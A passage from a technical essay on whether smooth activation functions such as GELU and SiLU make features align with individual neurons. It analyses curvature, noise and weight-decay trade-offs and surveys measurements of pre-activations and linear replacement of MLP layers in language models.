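| On or off | 0 |
| Always present, uniform | 0.4 |
| Normally distributed | 1 |
| Present 5% of the time, uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.2 |
| Present 5% of the time, uniform from −1 to 1 | 17.5 |

On/off features favour alignment the most. A straight line passes through any two points, so a straighter function doesn't help a neuron that takes only two values. Features that are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 when present, like those in the storage model, favour alignment if they are present more than about 6 percent of the time. Rarer ones slightly favour mixing.

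An offset changes the factor in front of the bracket but not the bracket, so it weakens or strengthens the preference without reversing it.

These results assume one neuron per feature, a free linear readout, no noise and pre-activations that are always small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. At larger scales GELU behaves like ReLU, which stores nonnegative features without error in the aligned code, however rare they are. The preferred orientation for rare nonnegative features can therefore change as the inputs grow. A layer with spare neurons can also use pairs of neurons with opposite weights, which removes the error at every scale, so neither orientation is preferred.

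The formula also concerns storage alone, not tasks such as computing absolute values.

### What it costs to keep signals small

A network can make GELU arbitrarily close to linear by shrinking its pre-activations, but the readout must then scale the features back up. GELU's slope near zero is ½, so a feature stored with standard deviation s needs a readout weight of about 2/s to return to a standard deviation of 1. This weight is about 2 when s = 1 and about 20 when s = 0.1.

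With independent noise of variance ν on each activation, a weight of 2/s produces an error of 4ν/s². Shrinking s by a factor of ten reduces the error from curvature by a factor of about 100 and raises the error from noise by the same factor. For normally distributed features, the total is roughly

4s²/π + 4ν/s²,

which is lowest at s = (πν)^¼. With ν = 0.0001, the best scale is 0.13 and the total error is 4.5 percent, half of it from curvature. A noisy layer can't become arbitrarily linear this way.

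Weight decay also discourages very small signals. Suppose the inputs and outputs of a neuron both have variance 1. The squared incoming weights then add up to s², and the squared readout weight is about 4/s². Their sum is lowest at s = 1.41, where it equals 4, and rises to about 400 at s = 0.1. Without other pressures, weight decay would push a zero-mean GELU neuron to a scale where its nonlinear share is close to its maximum. Theiss and colleagues study rules of this kind, which jointly minimise a penalty for producing activations and a penalty for reading them out.

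A positive offset makes the neuron nearly linear with a much smaller readout weight than shrinking its inputs does. With a mean of 2 and s = 0.5, the readout weight is about 1.9 and the nonlinear share is 0.05 percent. Getting close to that share by shrinking alone would take s = 0.02 and a readout weight of 100. The offset does add a constant activation of about 1.9, which matters if training penalises activity. If a GELU layer works in a near-linear range, positive biases are therefore a more likely cause than tiny inputs, unless something else in the network keeps its inputs small.

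### Can a weak preference decide the orientation?

For features that are always present and uniform, the aligned code has an error of about 0.5 percent at input scale s = 0.1, compared with 1.3 percent for a fully mixed code. At s = 0.01, both errors are 100 times smaller. The advantage of aligning features with neuron axes may therefore be too small at these scales for training to find the axes.

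The best solutions of a linear layer form a continuous ring of equal loss. In principle, any small extra term that depends on orientation is enough to make one point on the ring better than the others, because nothing else opposes it. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) prove this for one kind of symmetry breaking in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. They trained linear autoencoders with a different weight penalty on each hidden neuron. The loss is then lowest only when each neuron carries one principal component, a direction of greatest remaining variance in the data. Every local minimum is also a global one, so training cannot get permanently stuck at a worse solution.

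However, the networks took very long to rotate into place, even though they quickly learned to reconstruct the data. Bao and colleagues describe the loss as a narrow, nearly circular valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor. The steep sides limit how large a step gradient descent can take, and the gradient along the floor is small, so progress is slow. The problem gets worse as the number of hidden neurons grows. It barely shows in the training loss, so someone watching the loss curve would conclude that training had finished.

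Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, found the same two phases in models of data that change over time, including word embeddings for different historical periods. Rotation doesn't change the loss for each period, but a weak coupling between neighbouring periods favours a common orientation. An algorithm that handles the rotation separately converged orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Scaling the update for each weight individually, as Adam does, did not fix the slow convergence, because the valley runs along rotations, which change many weights together.

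Neither study used GELU, but the same geometry should apply. The curvature of the valley floor is proportional to the difference in loss between orientations, and that difference is proportional to s² when s is small. Reducing s from 1 to 0.1 would therefore reduce the curvature roughly 100-fold, and gradient descent with the same step size would need at least 100 times as many steps to align features with the neuron axes.

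Because GELU is smooth, the pull toward the axes also weakens as the code approaches them. For two features, the formula for the remaining error implies that a 5-degree rotation away from the axes produces only 3 percent of the increase at 45 degrees. With ReLU offsets for signed features, the same rotation produced 17 percent of the increase in energy. Even a GELU network that responds to the pull might therefore end up only approximately aligned with the axes.

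Other influences, possibly including Adam, can act without the curvature. The networks with linear outputs that ended up near their axes suggest that such influences can be strong enough to produce this alignment on their own. For ReLU and similar functions, Theiss and colleagues prove that minimizing the total squared weights can single out one pattern of similarities between inputs among networks that compute the same function, regardless of width. But like weight decay, this rule can't choose between rotations of a nearly linear layer.

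At s = 0.1 or below, the optimiser, the initial weights and training noise probably affect the orientation more than GELU's curvature does, so the activation function would be a doubtful explanation for any features found along the neuron axes of a trained network with such small pre-activations. At s = 1, the bend is as large as ReLU's and the valley is no longer shallow, so a smooth function gives a network almost no more freedom to rotate its features than ReLU does. Which case applies to a real model depends on the means and spreads of its pre-activations, which have to be measured.

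## How near-linear the MLP layers of trained transformers are

To know how nonlinear GELU or SiLU is for a particular neuron, we need the mean and standard deviation of its pre-activations. Researchers have mostly published less exact figures, such as the share of pre-activations below zero, the shape of their distribution or the largest values. Still, these figures make it seem unlikely that most neurons in language models work in a near-linear range.

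### Most pre-activations are negative

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) took two language models with 7 billion parameters and replaced the GELU in Falcon and the SiLU in Llama's gated units with ReLU. After further training on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 94 percent of the activations in Falcon and 62 percent in Llama were zero. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during this training, so roughly the same shares of pre-activations must have been negative in the original models.

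Other models show the same pattern. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70 percent of SiLU inputs in LLaMA-2 are negative. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 89 percent for GELU inputs in a 124-million-parameter GPT model.

A large positive offset is the easiest way to make a GELU neuron nearly linear, but these figures show that most neurons don't have one. In Falcon, even if every positive pre-activation came from a neuron that was always positive, those neurons would make up only 6 percent of the total.

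A neuron can also be nearly linear because its pre-activations are tiny, whatever share of them is negative. The table shows GELU's nonlinear share for normally distributed pre-activations with standard deviation s. When 90 percent of them are negative, their mean is 1.28 standard deviations below zero.

| Negative pre-activations | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 7% | 17% | 28% |
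| 90% | 2% | 17% | 64% | 89% |

In the five layers that Shvetsov and colleagues list for the GELU model, the maximum activation ranged from 10 to 43. GELU passes on large positive inputs almost unchanged, so some pre-activations must have been about that large too. If the pre-activations were normally distributed with s = 0.1, a value of 10 would lie about 100 standard deviations above the mean, so at least some neurons must have a much larger spread or a very long tail of high values.

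We can roughly estimate the scale of Llama's pre-activations. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that subtracting 1 before applying ReLU sets about 95 percent of activations to zero. About 62 percent of the pre-activations lie below 0, and another third lie between 0 and 1. A normal distribution with a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.75 fits both figures. With that distribution, SiLU's nonlinear share is about 21 percent, not far below ReLU's 26.7 percent for inputs centred at zero. But this estimate assumes all neurons have the same distribution. If their means differ a lot, each neuron's pre-activations vary less than the combined figures suggest.

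### Why pre-activations fall during training

Shvetsov and colleagues trace the negative values to the first steps of training. Let vⱼ be the effect of neuron j's activation aⱼ on the network's output, so that the output is

f = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

If the loss is half the squared distance between f and the target y, its gradient with respect to a positive ReLU pre-activation zᵢ is

vᵢ · (f − y) = Σⱼ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y.

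With random initial weights, the last term averages to zero. The sum contains aᵢ|vᵢ|², which is positive, and the other dot products are zero or positive on average because the effects of both neurons pass through the same active ReLUs in later layers. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers positive pre-activations.

The proof covers only ReLU networks at initialisation. In experiments, GELU and SiLU networks shifted the same way, though less strongly, even when the training data were random numbers. Batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean, largely prevented the shift. In an image classifier that used it with GELU, only 43 percent of pre-activations were negative. RMSNorm, the usual choice in current language models, doesn't subtract the mean.

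The drift can also restart. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, studied networks that learn a series of tasks. Each time the task changes, the readout still fits the old task, and correcting it pushes the average pre-activation down again. If the spread of the pre-activations also grows, the average can sink further.

They then tested whether the resulting loss of slope harms learning. In small MLPs, they restored a degraded network's activation slopes to their values from earlier in training, without changing its outputs at that moment. Its accuracy while learning the next task rose by 21 to 76 percentage points, depending on the setting.

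Most of these experiments used MLPs and convolutional networks without normalisation layers. Among the transformers, a small character-level model followed the proposed mechanism, an image model fitted it only partly, and Pythia-14m didn't lose its ability to learn new tasks. The study therefore helps explain how pre-activations can fall, but it doesn't show how far they fall in large language models.

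When a GELU neuron's inputs have a moderate spread, a negative offset has the opposite effect to a positive one. It moves the inputs towards the flat part of the curve, so the few that are still positive account for most of the variation in the output.

### Differences between neurons and layers

An average over a whole model could hide a minority of nearly linear neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) measured individual neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models, all of which use GELU. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across five copies of a model trained from different random initializations.

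For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies. They then repeated the search among random mixtures of that other copy's neurons and subtracted the resulting correlation from the first. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1.2 percent of neurons were universal, compared with 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 Small.

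Universal neurons typically had large negative biases and low average pre-activations, with occasional high values. Many responded to something clear, such as a comma in the previous token. The monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy model also had negative biases, so in both cases the neurons that most clearly match a feature seem to be strongly nonlinear. This doesn't show that the nonlinearity caused the match, because a neuron that carries one rare feature has a skewed distribution whatever its activation function.

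The remaining neurons usually had nearly normal pre-activation distributions, as we would expect if they mix many features. This doesn't show whether the neurons are nearly linear, since a normal distribution can have any mean and spread. Gurnee and colleagues mainly report each neuron's rank within its layer, which doesn't give the scale either.

The neurons most likely to be nearly linear are those whose pre-activations are positive on almost every token. Most of them are in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal, meaning that they recur in other copies of the model. Almost all have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, which Gurnee and colleagues list as unexplained. If such a neuron operates on the straight part of GELU, it would subtract from the residual stream some of what it reads there. A group of neurons could do this equally well in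 a rotated basis, which might explain why so few of them are universal.

Layers also differ in how closely their pre-activations follow a normal distribution. *Sliding Networks* (2026) examines a small GPT model with 3,072 GELU neurons in each of its 12 blocks. For one token at a time, it measures the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations across neurons. Excess kurtosis measures heavy tails and is zero for a normal distribution. After training, it was between 29 and 79 in the first block, while the median over all blocks was 0.5. A normal approximation may therefore work in many layers and fail badly in the first.

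### Choosing the input scale

Designers can also set the input scale on purpose. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that keeps its hidden states and its neurons' weight vectors at length 1. Before any rescaling, each SiLU input is the dot product of two vectors of length 1. For random vectors in d dimensions, this dot product has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d is 1,024. At that scale, SiLU(x) is almost exactly x/2, with a nonlinear share of 0.05 percent.

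Loshchilov and colleagues multiply these inputs by √d to benefit from SiLU's nonlinearity. This raises the standard deviation to 1 and the nonlinear share to about 20 percent. Each neuron also has a learned scale factor, which they interpret as a measure of SiLU's nonlinearity. A factor near zero makes SiLU almost linear, and a large one makes it behave like ReLU. Fixing these factors and several others, instead of learning them, reduced accuracy only slightly.

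This problem is less severe in an ordinary transformer. Its normalisation layers give the MLP's input a length of about √d, so the spread of the pre-activations depends on the size of the weights. If d is 768 and the weights are initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, then before training the pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.55 and GELU's nonlinear share is about 19 percent.

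*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) tests how small inputs to the activation function affect performance in a simpler network. The network's input and weight vectors have length 1 and its hidden layer has no bias, so every pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. In this range, GELU and SiLU gave worse classification results than ReLU. Multiplying the pre-activations by 4 or 16 almost removed the difference, leaving median gaps of at most 0.13 percentage points. Networks that need the activation function's nonlinearity can therefore benefit from larger pre-activations.

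Comparing activation functions by performance alone tells us little about the scale a network has chosen. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters using functions of the form

xσ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β.

Here β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 is close to GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. The models performed about equally well. But without a gate, a SiLU network can reproduce a β = 8 network exactly by multiplying its incoming weights and biases by eight and dividing its readout weights by eight. *IGLU* (Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto, 2026) describes the corresponding family for GELU, xΦ(*a*x), which approaches x/2 as *a* shrinks and ReLU as *a* grows.

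### Replacing MLP layers with linear maps

Another approach is to remove the nonlinearity and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of each MLP layer on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He fitted a linear map plus a constant to each layer by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. He replaced one MLP layer at a time with its linear map, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and measured perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values mean better predictions.

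| Model | Smallest increase in perplexity | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

Balogh tested every layer of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, but only five or six in each of the smaller Pythia models. The table omits GPT-2 Medium's layer 0, which he describes as catastrophic to replace. Both model families use GELU, so the activation function can't explain why GPT-2 tolerates replacement so much better. He suggests the difference may come from how Pythia arranges its attention and MLP blocks and how it encodes position.

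The average increase in loss hides large differences between tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, linear replacement raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 or more on the worst 5 percent. Balogh tried to predict which tokens needed the nonlinear layer from the tokens alone, but lists made from one set of Wikipedia articles were almost useless on another. Whether a token needed the nonlinear layer depended more on the surrounding text than on the token itself.

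Replacing the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps all at once raised perplexity by 17.9 percent, although replacing any one of them alone raised it by at most about 2.5 percent. After further training, the model with all four linear layers had a perplexity 13.5 percent below the original model's. Balogh concludes that the original MLPs in these layers were harmful. His control weakens that conclusion, because the same amount of training without any linear layers lowered perplexity by 14.8 percent. Only a version that learned to mix the linear and nonlinear paths beat the control, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent.

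### A linear layer can contain nonlinear neurons

Even if a linear map can replace an MLP layer with little loss in performance, the layer's neurons may not be nearly linear. Balogh offers near-linear neurons as one possible explanation for why such replacements work, noting that GELU is close to x above 1 and close to zero below −3. But a neuron whose activation function has two straight parts is nearly linear only if its inputs stay on one of them. ReLU is straight everywhere except at its corner, yet a linear fit leaves more than a quarter of its variance unexplained when the inputs are centred at zero.

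The pairs of opposite neurons described earlier are a counterexample, because GELU, SiLU and ReLU all satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = z exactly at every scale.

We can therefore build an MLP layer in which every neuron has a partner with opposite input weights, bias and output weights. If a pair has the pre-activations 2 and −2, GELU returns 1.95 and −0.05, and the difference is 2. The layer is exactly linear, even if its inputs are made 100 times larger, so replacing it with its linear map would not change perplexity. Yet each neuron has a nonlinear share of 27.7 percent when the pre-activations have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.

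Some of a trained layer's nonlinearity can cancel even if the layer contains no exact pairs. For example, a layer could have d independent, normally distributed inputs and 4d GELU neurons with random input weights and pre-activations that again have a standard deviation of 1. If each neuron's output weights equal its input weights, the linear parts of the activations reinforce one another, while the curved parts largely cancel. We calculate that a linear map then leaves about 7 percent of the layer's output variance unexplained, compared with 27.7 percent for a single neuron.

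Balogh also argues that adding up thousands of neurons averages out their small nonlinear parts, but whether this happens depends on the output weights. If they are random and unrelated to the input weights, the linear parts cancel as much as the nonlinear parts, and the layer's unexplained share stays at 27.7 percent however many neurons it has.

The residual stream can also hide nonlinearity, as Balogh points out. Suppose the MLP's output is a tenth as long as the vector it is added to, and a linear map misses 30 percent of the output's variance. The error is then only about 0.3 percent of the stream's squared length. If perplexity rises only slightly when a linear map replaces the layer, the layer could be nearly linear or it could contribute little. Replacing the layer's output with a constant would help to separate the two, because perplexity should again rise only slightly if the layer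 contributes little.

It is safer to infer that a layer has strongly nonlinear neurons because a linear map replaces it poorly than to infer that its neurons are nearly linear because a linear map replaces it well. Even the safer inference can fail, though. Adding the activations of two GELU neurons with inputs z and −z cancels their linear parts and leaves only the curved part, even when z is small. Nearly linear neurons can therefore form a layer that no linear map can approximate. But their curved part is small, so they would need large output weights to make it useful, and weight decay discourages large weights. The 513 percent increase in Pythia-2.8B's first layer is therefore good evidence that some of its neurons are strongly nonlinear, while the 1.9 percent increase in layer 10 leaves the question open.

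The polynomial fits of Belrose and Rigg have the same limitation, because they approximate a network's output rather than its individual neurons. Belrose and Rigg calculated linear and quadratic approximations from the weights and simple statistics of the inputs. They tested the linear approximation on a small ReLU network for handwritten digits. When they removed from each image the four directions most important to the approximation, the original network's accuracy fell below 50 percent, so the approximation had captured something the network relied on. The formulas also work for GELU and gated layers, but this experiment provides no evidence about the MLPs in a trained transformer.

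### Gated units are nonlinear even when SiLU is nearly straight

Llama's MLP blocks multiply SiLU(u) by a second pre-activation, v, and this product would be nonlinear even if SiLU were linear. When u is small, the neuron outputs approximately uv/2. If u and v are normally distributed with mean zero, uv/2 is uncorrelated with both of them, so a linear function of u and v explains none of its variance.

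Such a neuron becomes nearly linear if v hardly varies. Let v have mean μ and standard deviation τ, independently of u. A linear fit then leaves

τ²/(μ² + τ²)

of the output's variance unexplained, which is 50 percent when τ equals μ and 1 percent when τ is a tenth of μ. Pairing neurons with opposite u doesn't make the block linear either, because the difference between their outputs is uv. The estimate of 21 percent for Llama covers SiLU alone and may greatly understate how nonlinear its MLP neurons are.

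In extreme cases SiLU can return its input almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compares SiLU's input and output vectors on the first token of random sequences, in the MLP layer where that token produces unusually large values. If large positive entries made up most of the input vector's length, the cosine similarity and the ratio of output length to input length would both be near 1. If the inputs were tiny, the similarity would still be near 1, but the ratio would be near 0.5.

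LLaMA-2-7B had a similarity of 0.97 and a ratio of 0.81, which the paper counts as approximately the identity. None of the other five models met that standard. QwQ-32B had a similarity of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.12, as we would expect if SiLU suppressed large negative inputs. The results concern one unusual token in one layer, so they don't show how MLP layers behave on typical text.

Gating may also change where a network stores its features. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on tasks such as addition modulo 113, which networks often solve by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. Single neurons were less closely tied to particular frequencies with gated units than in an ordinary MLP. The frequencies were still present in a small set of directions that principal component analysis could recover.

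Using GELU instead of SiLU in the gate made no material difference. Gated units have privileged neuron axes, but in these small networks they stored the relevant structure less along those axes than an ungated MLP did.

### Comparing ReLU, GELU and SiLU language models

None of these studies settles whether features align more closely with neurons in ReLU language models than in GELU or SiLU ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained models suited to this comparison, with the same architecture and data but different activation functions. However, they compared performance and the share of inactive neurons, not the directions of features. Shvetsov and colleagues also compared several functions in the same architecture, measuring performance and negative pre-activations. The SoLU experiment measured how many neurons people could interpret, but SoLU isn't an elementwise function.

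Gurnee and colleagues' method, which compares neurons with random mixtures of neurons, could help test directly whether the bend in the activation function causes features to align with neurons. Researchers could train several copies of a model with each activation function, using the same data and optimiser, and measure how far the original neurons outperform the mixtures. They would also need each neuron's mean and standard deviation. If GELU models showed weaker alignment only where their neurons were nearly linear, that would support the bend as the cause. If alignment were just as strong in nearly linear neurons, another cause, such as the optimiser, would be more likely.
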